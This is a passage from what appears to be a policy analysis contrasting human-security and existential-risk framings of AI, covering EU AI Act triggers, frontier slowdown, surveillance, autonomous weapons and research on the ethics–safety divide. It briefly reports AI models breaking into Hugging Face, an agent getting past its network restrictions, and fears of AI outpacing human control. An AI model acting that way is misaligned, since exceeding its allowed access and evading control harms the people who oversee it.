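The reverse claim is that attention to present harms leaves too little for catastrophe. The state reports fit this claim better than the distraction hypothesis, because most of them mention discrimination and none mentions AI pursuing its own goals. Newsom's decisions also fit it, since he approved laws on present harms and vetoed a bill on catastrophe. But he said that the bill could burden California's AI companies and did not address the dangers of smaller models, so concern about present harms such as deepfakes may have played no part in the veto.

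Nobody seems to have properly tested the reverse claim either, which is that talk of present harms draws attention away from extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate risks, and they plot its average ratings in Study 3 beside those of the other groups. But the article estimates only the effects of extinction headlines, so it doesn't directly estimate whether reading about immediate risks lowered concern about extinction. In research, the growth of safety papers is at least as strong evidence against the reverse claim as the steady share of ethics papers is against the original one.

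Trippenbach and colleagues expect present harms to help the case for preventing catastrophe. Outrage over a chatbot's part in a suicide could lead to laws that impose safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. Regulators could later use the same powers against larger dangers. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

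## Where do the two framings call for different policies?

People who worry about present-day harm and people who worry about extinction want different things from governments in some areas of AI policy and much the same things in others. Few of the officials and campaigners involved use the term "human security", so both positions in the table are inferences from the definitions and from what people with each concern ask for.

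| Choice | Starting from human security | Starting from existential risk | Common ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What should trigger regulation? | The use of a system on people, such as in hiring or benefits | The capability of a model, before anyone uses it | One law can contain both triggers |
| Should development of the most capable models slow down? | It depends on who gains and who loses | Yes, or governments should at least build the means to slow it | Outside checks on developers |
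| How much surveillance is acceptable? | Little, because surveillance is itself a threat | Possibly a great deal, if one person could cause a catastrophe | Preventing a permanent tyranny |
| What should governments do about autonomous weapons? | Ban those that target people, with or without the great powers | Stop wars from escalating, above all between nuclear powers | A ban on unpredictable weapons |
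| Who should decide? | Everyone whom AI affects | At least the few states and companies that build the most capable models | Independent scientific advice |

### What should trigger regulation?

A law can apply when somebody uses AI for a sensitive purpose, or when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Concern for human security is a reason to regulate use. The Dutch tax authority's risk model was simple by today's standards, and much of the Xinjiang police app consisted of if-then rules, so a law based on capability would not have applied to either.

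The existential risk framing favors policies based on what a model can do, because a model can be dangerous before anyone puts it to use. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The European Union's AI Act contains both triggers. It sorts uses into four levels of risk (EBX News, *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*, 2024). It bans a few uses. High-risk uses, such as recruitment and loan decisions, require good data, logs of what the system did, and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes have disclosure requirements, and most other systems have none.

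Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The rules take effect in stages. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

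| Date | What takes effect |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits |
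| 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties on high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

Industry pressure and practical difficulty explain this timetable better than the influence of people worried about catastrophe, even though the duties on the most capable models went ahead while those on hiring and benefits slipped by 16 months. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause on both sets of duties. The technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were also late. The high-risk rules probably met more resistance in Europe because they bind thousands of European employers, banks and public bodies, whereas the systemic-risk rules bind a handful of developers, most of them American. The Act also counts harm to public health and fundamental rights as systemic risk, so the concept does not belong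 to the existential framing alone.

The delay matters for human security because the existing bans forbid only part of what happened in the Netherlands. According to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025), the Commission's guidance rules out predicting welfare fraud from unrelated personal data such as a person's origin. But a family that a lawful system flags by mistake still needs the logs and human oversight that the postponed duties would require.

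Each trigger also has gaps. A list of sensitive uses covers only what legislators thought of, and the original Act did not ban using AI to undress people in photographs. The EU added a ban after Grok users did this on a huge scale. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms. The ban covers tools made for this purpose and services that fail to protect against it. It therefore depends partly on missing safeguards, which are also a main concern of people who fear that chatbots will help terrorists make pathogens.

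Enforcement has barely begun. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court, though services hosted outside the EU will be harder to reach.

A capability trigger has the opposite problem. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

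Another advantage of rules on use for poorer countries is that any government can enforce them within its borders. In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok over explicit deepfakes. Danish (2026) mentions the blocks in *AI and the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Neither country could have made Grok's developer, xAI, test its models before release. Capability rules work mainly for governments with developers on their territory or a market too large for developers to leave.

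### Should frontier development slow down?

In late July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" refers to the most capable models at any given time. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case AI systems start designing their successors faster than people can understand or control them. Nolan notes that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

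The signatories turned to a government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slow, careful pace to a race. If one slows down, the other can take the lead by speeding up. If one speeds up, the other loses its customers by slowing down. Each company therefore does better by speeding up, whatever its rival does, and both end up in a race neither wanted. A promise to slow down solves this only if somebody can check it and punish those who break it. For this reason, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to agree on a common pace that third parties could verify.

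People who start from existential risk have a simple argument for slowing down. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in the spread of human civilisation. If the future might last a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of it, so almost any reduction in risk justifies the delay. Thorstad's objections apply here too, since the result depends on expecting a very long future.

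If only people now alive count, the harm from delay is much larger relative to the harm from extinction. Suppose that waiting a year for better AI would deprive 100 million people, an invented figure, of one secure year each. That is 10⁸ secure person-years, compared with the 3.2 × 10¹¹ that an extinction would destroy in the earlier worked example. The delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. A smaller reduction would be enough if slowing down also protected some people from losing their jobs.

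Developing countries have reason to care about that cost. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the countries of the Global South. Danish warns that they could become mere suppliers of data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. He reports that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries, and that closing the gap by 2030 would cost an estimated $2.6 to 2.8 trillion.

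This claim is closer to human development than to human security, but the two connect where AI protects people from sudden losses. *What the India AI summit taught us* (Latif, 2026) reports that in 2025 a programme texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million Indian farmers.

Such forecasts don't need the newest general-purpose model, so a pause in frontier training would probably not have stopped them. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that heavily indebted governments should concentrate on putting existing AI to good use. A frontier slowdown would leave them largely free to do that. They would probably still lose something, because the best models become cheap over time and a slowdown would delay this.

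The conflict is much sharper over how to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the big American companies slow down together and that Washington further restrict China's access to advanced chips. He wanted any global slowdown, especially in the near term, to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. That weekend the BRICS countries, a group of 11 states including China, India and Brazil, declared that AI offered "immense opportunity" for growth, as The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026) reported. A government in that group could see Amodei's plan as a way of keeping its country behind.

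Access and safety also conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. China promised the other BRICS members an open-source community, and UNDP favours open software for developing countries. Open models reduce dependence on a few foreign companies. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. A government worried about engineered pathogens would restrict the most capable open models, while one worried about dependence would subsidise them.

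Some researchers and leaders from developing countries are also concerned about catastrophe. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* has a Kenyan lead author, Cecil Abungu, who is affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, backed Amodei's call for external checks and government oversight in a speech that also praised AI's potential.

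Governments have so far done more about checks on AI than about the speed of its development. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team test those controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

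In December the companies agreed to have the auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord sets no limit on the pace of development. Campaigners who want such a limit have started a movement called Team Human, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*.

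The accord's focus on hacking and biological threats comes from worries about large-scale danger. Its voluntary form reflects the companies' interests and the administration's dislike of regulation. The administration had still been willing to delay particular models that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals, so national security explains these delays better than concern for humanity or for individual people.

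### How much surveillance is acceptable?

Bostrom makes the best-known case for extensive surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody has drawn one yet. He imagines a world in which physics had allowed people to make nuclear bombs at home from common materials. Some would have used them, and no city would have been safe.

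His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require cooperation, and people act from very different motives.

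Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing, and effective global governance. He doubts that the first two would be enough on their own. As an example of such policing, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He does not claim that his hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyranny.

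Some arithmetic shows why he thinks policing would have to be so thorough and why it would be so dangerous. If one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could, a world of 8 billion would contain 8,000 such people. If everyone had the means, a system that caught 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

If the same system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, that would be 8 million innocent people, about a thousand for every real plotter. Officers would have to clear them quickly, and the detentions in Xinjiang show what can happen when officials are under pressure to act on the flags instead.

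Freedom from fear includes freedom from fear of the state's police, so surveillance on this scale would be a major failure of human security. Even a system that never made a mistake would leave people afraid to protest or to visit a mosque. A defender of human security could accept such surveillance only if catastrophe were nearly certain without it, and Bostrom does not claim to have shown that.

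The existential risk framing also gives a reason for caution. Ord and Greaves count a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, and a government with Bostrom's panopticon would be very hard to overthrow. Anyone who recommends the panopticon to prevent one existential catastrophe has to show that it would not make another more likely.

Both sides can agree more easily on watching dangerous materials than on watching people. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for the sequences of known pathogens. Inspectors would check whether companies are keeping to a slowdown mainly by monitoring large data centres, since frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in one or a few places. Such monitoring becomes less adequate as training takes less computing power. If a dangerous model could one day be trained on a few ordinary computers, inspectors would have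 to look into private homes and offices, and the two sides would again disagree about watching people.

Governments have both restricted AI surveillance and left room for it, though not because of Bostrom's argument. The EU's AI Act bans police from using AI to identify people in public in real time, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. It also bans building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV footage. But the Act does not apply to national security, where governments have the strongest motive for surveillance.

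Third World Network reports that two civil society coalitions asked for a global moratorium on selling and using high-risk systems such as remote biometric recognition and spyware. Public order and the state's hold on power are enough to explain why governments have expanded surveillance in places such as Xinjiang, without any appeal to human extinction.

### What should governments do about autonomous weapons?

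An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The person who launches it may not know exactly whom it will hit, or when and where. Some of these weapons contain no AI. Lavender and the other Israeli targeting tools used in Gaza fall outside the definition because officers approve the strikes, however briefly they look at each name. A treaty limited to fully autonomous weapons would therefore not cover one of the best-documented uses of AI in war.

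To protect civilians, the International Committee of the Red Cross asks states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, makes similar demands. The laws of war already require commanders who use these weapons to tell civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, which is difficult when they don't know where a weapon will strike.

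The obvious model is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which also harm whoever sets them off. Supporters of human security often count the treaty among their main achievements. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, ended in 1996 without a ban. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate one separately, and 122 signed it the following year. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

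Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but they have risen since. The Mine Ban Treaty contributed to the fall, as did mine clearance and the end of several wars. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A ban without the great powers can save many lives, but members that border a power outside it may leave.

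People concerned with existential risk worry more about escalation. If both sides in a crisis rely on autonomous weapons, the machines could react to each other faster than officers can step in, and a border incident between nuclear powers could become a war before anyone decided to fight one. Only the states that have such arsenals can reduce this danger. Presidents Biden and Xi took one step in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty that all the smaller states signed and the great powers refused would do little to prevent escalation, even if it protected many civilians.

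The two concerns still overlap considerably. Unpredictable weapons endanger civilians and make escalation more likely, so a ban on them serves both aims. The Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, also campaigns for a treaty. One of its arguments is that a small group could launch huge numbers of cheap lethal drones, which would make them weapons of mass destruction.

States parties to the 1980 convention met in Geneva in November 2026. Before the meeting, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, and seven countries led by Brazil formally proposed talks on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them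 can block a proposal. Several formal sessions had already been cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

On 21 November, the parties agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an "instrument" and would recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

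Neither framing explains this result well. A treaty against unpredictable weapons would have addressed the concerns of both, and a large majority of states wanted binding rules. The states that opposed them were major arms producers that expect these weapons to be useful in war.

Some observers and former officers quoted by InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) say that states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, as Canada did over landmines. This is a reasonable next step for protecting civilians if the expert talks fail. The slow consensus talks are still worth having to address the danger of escalation, because Russia and the United States take part in them.

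### Who decides?

Since 2023 governments have discussed AI at a series of summits, where each host country sets the agenda and chooses the guests.

| Summit | Main emphasis | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | Safety of the most capable models | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that warned of possible "catastrophic" harm |
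| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment and AI in the public interest | About 60 countries signed a statement, but the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access | A declaration on sharing AI resources more widely |

The emphasis moved away from catastrophe at each step, but not clearly towards human security. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI around the Paris summit, and the New Delhi meeting reportedly produced more than $200 billion in pledges and deals. These sums suggest that the hosts were largely competing for industry. In New Delhi, Guterres asked for a much smaller fund of $3 billion to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

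The UN runs two newer bodies that every member state helped to create. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviewed the July attack, assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and its members serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where every government has an equal seat. It first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

The case for a small group is that only a few actors can prevent an AI catastrophe. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's UN ambassador and a co-chair of the Dialogue, told UN News' *Africa* that frontier developers are basically concentrated in two countries, the United States and China. Those two could agree to slow frontier development, which the other 191 UN members could not do without them. A small group can also act faster.

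The case for including everyone is that those left out also bear part of the risk. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Her complaint is a practical form of Hobson and Corry's objection that somebody always decides what "humanity" needs. The objection also applies to existential risk, since extinction would kill the Congolese too, and they have no vote in Washington or Beijing.

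Once governments had an equal seat, however, they did not simply put human security first. According to the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and infrastructure. Most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first. Governments' priorities fit their economic interests and the needs of countries where most people are offline. But a citizen who fears her own government's facial recognition may not share those priorities, so an equal voice for every state does not ensure that every person is represented.

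The Panel comes closer than the summits to serving both framings. One co-chair is Bengio, who warned in July that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause "catastrophic harm". The other is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner best known for her work on disinformation. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas covered by the Panel's first report, including security, economic effects, human rights and child safety. Neither UN body can bind a state or a company. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the appointment of the Panel's members in February 2026.

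## Can the two framings be combined?

The UN's scientific panel includes both concerns, but that does not show that they belong together. Several writers think they do. Some argue that present harms could build up into an existential catastrophe, others that the same people have reason to fear both dangers, and others that researchers on each side could solve problems together.

### Can present harms build up into an existential catastrophe?

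*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has one main cause, such as a superintelligent AI that takes control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

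Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. She calls it MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The first four steps happen side by side, and the rest follow in sequence:

1. AI-generated propaganda pollutes public information so badly that rational debate becomes almost impossible.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
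3. Governments, including democratic ones, watch people constantly. People censor themselves and lose trust in institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents at once.
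6. Financial markets, which were already unstable, collapse. Protests and riots follow.
7. Distrust and disinformation make it harder to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail.
8. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

For the damage to keep building up, the harms would have to reinforce each other faster than societies repair them. In the Dutch benefits scandal, harms reinforced each other within families until the courts and parliament stepped in. Such corrections, even late ones, would have to fail repeatedly in many countries.

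The scenario also needs a trigger that a healthy society would survive and a weakened one would not. A simultaneous blackout on three continents would be a disaster for any society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes an AI-driven cyberattack easier to imagine, but it came nowhere near causing a blackout of that size.

Finally, no part of the world could recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid-19 is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent, because most of the activity it interrupted resumed within a few years.

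She leaves the critical thresholds and the probabilities for later research, and suggests computer simulations as a next step. She sees no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That is fair, because both rest largely on scenarios, but it does not make either of them likely. She also mentions a weaker version, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that humanity could survive. This version is much easier to defend because it doesn't require a permanent collapse.

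### Present AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a more modest claim. They borrow the term "risk factor" from Ord, who uses it for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. His standard example is a war between great powers. They argue that AI already in use can be a risk factor for dangers that exist without it:

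| Effect of present or near-term AI | How it could raise existential risk |
| --- | --- |
| Rivalry between states over AI | Makes war with nuclear or biological weapons more likely, diverts attention from other dangers, and tempts developers to skip safety work |
| Feeds and search engines that spread misinformation | Weaken the public response to pandemics and climate change, and make political compromise harder |
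| Surveillance of citizens | Helps a repressive regime become permanent |
| The growing power of technology companies | Gives them more influence over the laws meant to restrain them |
| AI in cyberattacks | Increases tension between states |
| Energy used to train AI | Adds to greenhouse gas emissions |

These links are easier to believe than a complete path to collapse, since each only has to make an existing danger somewhat worse. For example, false claims about vaccines spread widely on social media during the Covid-19 pandemic and could do more damage in a deadlier one. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate the size of any effect and deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so their account cannot show whether present AI raises existential risk overall.

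They tentatively rank the effects by how many sources of existential risk each one affects. Rivalry between states ranks as especially important because it affects five of the six sources they consider. Surveillance seems less concerning because it affects only the risk of a permanent repressive regime. They call these conclusions highly uncertain.

### Would this change what human security advocates want?

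If present harms raise existential risk, reducing them also lowers that risk. In the earlier worked example, Measure A spared 10 million people five years of insecurity each, a direct gain of 5 × 10⁷ secure person-years. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global shock, and that present AI harms raise the chance of never recovering from it from 1% to 2%. These figures are invented. The harms then add 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, to existential risk.

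If measure A undoes a hundredth of that, it lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. For people now alive, this adds at most 10⁻⁵ × 3.2 × 10¹¹ = 3.2 million secure person-years, about 6% of the direct gain. If the 10¹⁸ future years of life in Bostrom's estimate also count, it adds 10¹³ years, 200,000 times the direct gain.

For someone who counts only living people, the causal argument slightly strengthens a case that human security advocates already make. For someone who counts all future people, it provides nearly the whole reason to act, and present harms then rank by how much they contribute to a possible collapse rather than by how much their victims suffer. The surveillance of Uyghurs, one of the gravest cases for human security, would rank below rivalry between governments, and sexual deepfakes would probably rank lower still.

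The argument does support one practical change. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Financial regulators already look for weaknesses that spread from bank to bank, and she wants something similar for AI. Human security analysts also trace how one harm leads to another, but usually for particular people or groups. Doing so across whole sectors would be new for most of them. People harmed by a system would still need access to their files, a lawyer and compensation.

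### Who has reason to fear both?

In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby, a foreign policy specialist in Washington, argues that existential and near-term risks both have profound effects worldwide. Her argument does not depend on present harms leading to a catastrophe. AI that takes part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons would endanger everyone, even though only a few states have such weapons. Biased facial recognition and sexual deepfakes are already hurting people. She wants governments to develop approaches to both kinds of risk instead of arguing that limited resources rule one out.

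She is right that nobody has to ignore either danger, but a government that works on both still has to decide how much to spend on each, and her argument doesn't show how. She also defines existential risk as catastrophic harm to humanity, whether or not it is permanent, which makes the two kinds of risk look more alike than they are under Ord's definition.

Her more useful point is about who takes part in the debate. She thinks the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and Britain's 2023 summit have had too much influence, and wants the UN and the Non-Aligned Movement, which brings together countries from across the Global South, to do more. Both could draw attention to dangers that rich countries overlook, such as AI systems that shut people out of banking, or the collection of data in war zones without regard for privacy.

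Abungu and co-authors set out in detail why such countries should care about "highly capable AI", meaning systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable work. They begin with existing weaknesses, including fragile state institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour. AI could make these worse in six ways:

- a much harsher economy
- more destructive armed conflict
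- repressive governments that are harder to remove
- manipulation on a scale nobody has seen before
- deeper cultural subordination
- the loss of human control, with many deaths and possibly human extinction

The economic danger comes through trade. Many poorer countries compete on low wages. If AI can do telemarketing or computer support, companies in rich countries may bring that work home and automate it. Robots could later do the same to factory jobs. Most of the gains would go to the countries that build AI, while poorer countries would lose export income they need for health and education.

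Five of these six dangers are clearly human security concerns, and only the last is obviously existential. A repressive government in one country, however long it lasted, would not be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition unless it spread to the whole world. But all six dangers get worse as AI becomes more capable. A country worried only about jobs and war therefore has its own reason to want a say in how companies develop frontier AI, even if it thinks extinction is very unlikely.

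This is a stronger basis for an alliance than a shared fear of extinction, but Abungu and co-authors acknowledge that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up much of these governments' attention and money. A health ministry that cannot pay its nurses may agree with the argument and still send nobody to a meeting on frontier AI. The alliance could also break down over remedies, since a slowdown that keeps American companies in the lead might reduce the last danger but not the first.

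### How far apart are the researchers?

Two recent studies tried to quantify how far AI ethics and AI safety researchers work separately, a divide that people had mostly described from impressions. Both favour closer cooperation between the fields.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often the safety and ethics communities write papers together. They collected more than 100,000 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers. Of the ties between co-authors, 83.1% were within one community, compared with about half if the two communities mixed at random.

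The divide is real but probably less stark than the headline figure of 83.1% suggests. Roytburg and Miller labelled 51% of authors "mixed" because their papers contained keywords from both lists. Yet the separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% if every tie joins people from those two groups. The headline figure therefore seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign them to one side.

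Roytburg and Miller also say in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but they measured authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few very well-connected people link much of this network whatever the labels are, so the result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

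Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. Of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from published research, laboratories and individual researchers, up to July 2025. A language model scored the papers from 1 to 4 on how directly they engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how far they combined the ideas of both fields.

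| Type of paper | Engages with the other field? | Combines both fields' ideas? | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengaged | No | No | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Coexisting | No | Yes | 72 |
| Bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Confrontational | Yes | No | 32 |

The "disengaged" category includes papers that mention the other field only in passing, and 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers refer to the other field at least once. There is also no comparison with other pairs of neighbouring fields. Most technical papers probably don't discuss the positions of a neighbouring field, so 95.4% may be fairly ordinary.

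The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and their agreement with the model was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found them convincing, which makes the check less independent.

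The study is more informative about where the two fields meet, which is on questions of values much more than on engineering. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning in AI, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. They ask, for example, whose values a model should follow when developers train it on human preferences. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers.

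AI ethics and AI safety are imperfect proxies for human security and existential risk. Much safety research is about ordinary reliability rather than extinction, and ethics conferences seldom cover hunger, displacement or debt collection, which are major concerns for UNDP. Neither study could have detected Ord's appearance at UNDP's colloquium, which brought the two framings into direct contact.

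Some researchers would go further than cooperation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether that harm is biased hiring or a terrorist attack. They say many people in the field would accept this definition but in practice treat work on bias and privacy as marginal. The label matters because it affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want each project judged on its merits, which would remove an arbitrary barrier. Comparing projects would still require a common measure of merit, and expected value, a poverty threshold and priority for the worst-off can rank the same projects differently.

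### Which remedies serve both aims?

Incident reporting is probably the easiest remedy for the two framings to share. Reports from many people can reveal a pattern that no single victim could see. Dutch parents who received unexplained debts in different towns might have learned much earlier that others had the same problem. Reports from inside AI companies can reveal near misses, such as an agent getting past its network restrictions. A shared system would need both kinds of report, because company reports would miss most wrongful debts and public reports would miss nearly everything that happens in a laboratory.

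Independent audits can also serve both framings. An auditor with access to a model and its records can look for discrimination, security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. Roytburg and Miller suggest that methods safety researchers developed for examining the inner workings of models could help ethics researchers trace the source of a bias. They also propose joint tests, in which a model would have to resist attempts to get around its safeguards while treating different groups fairly.

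Researchers have made little use of this shared ground. Among the bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight, such as audits and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 from AI ethics did. Ethics researchers have worked extensively on audits elsewhere, particularly audits for bias, so the subject interests both fields.

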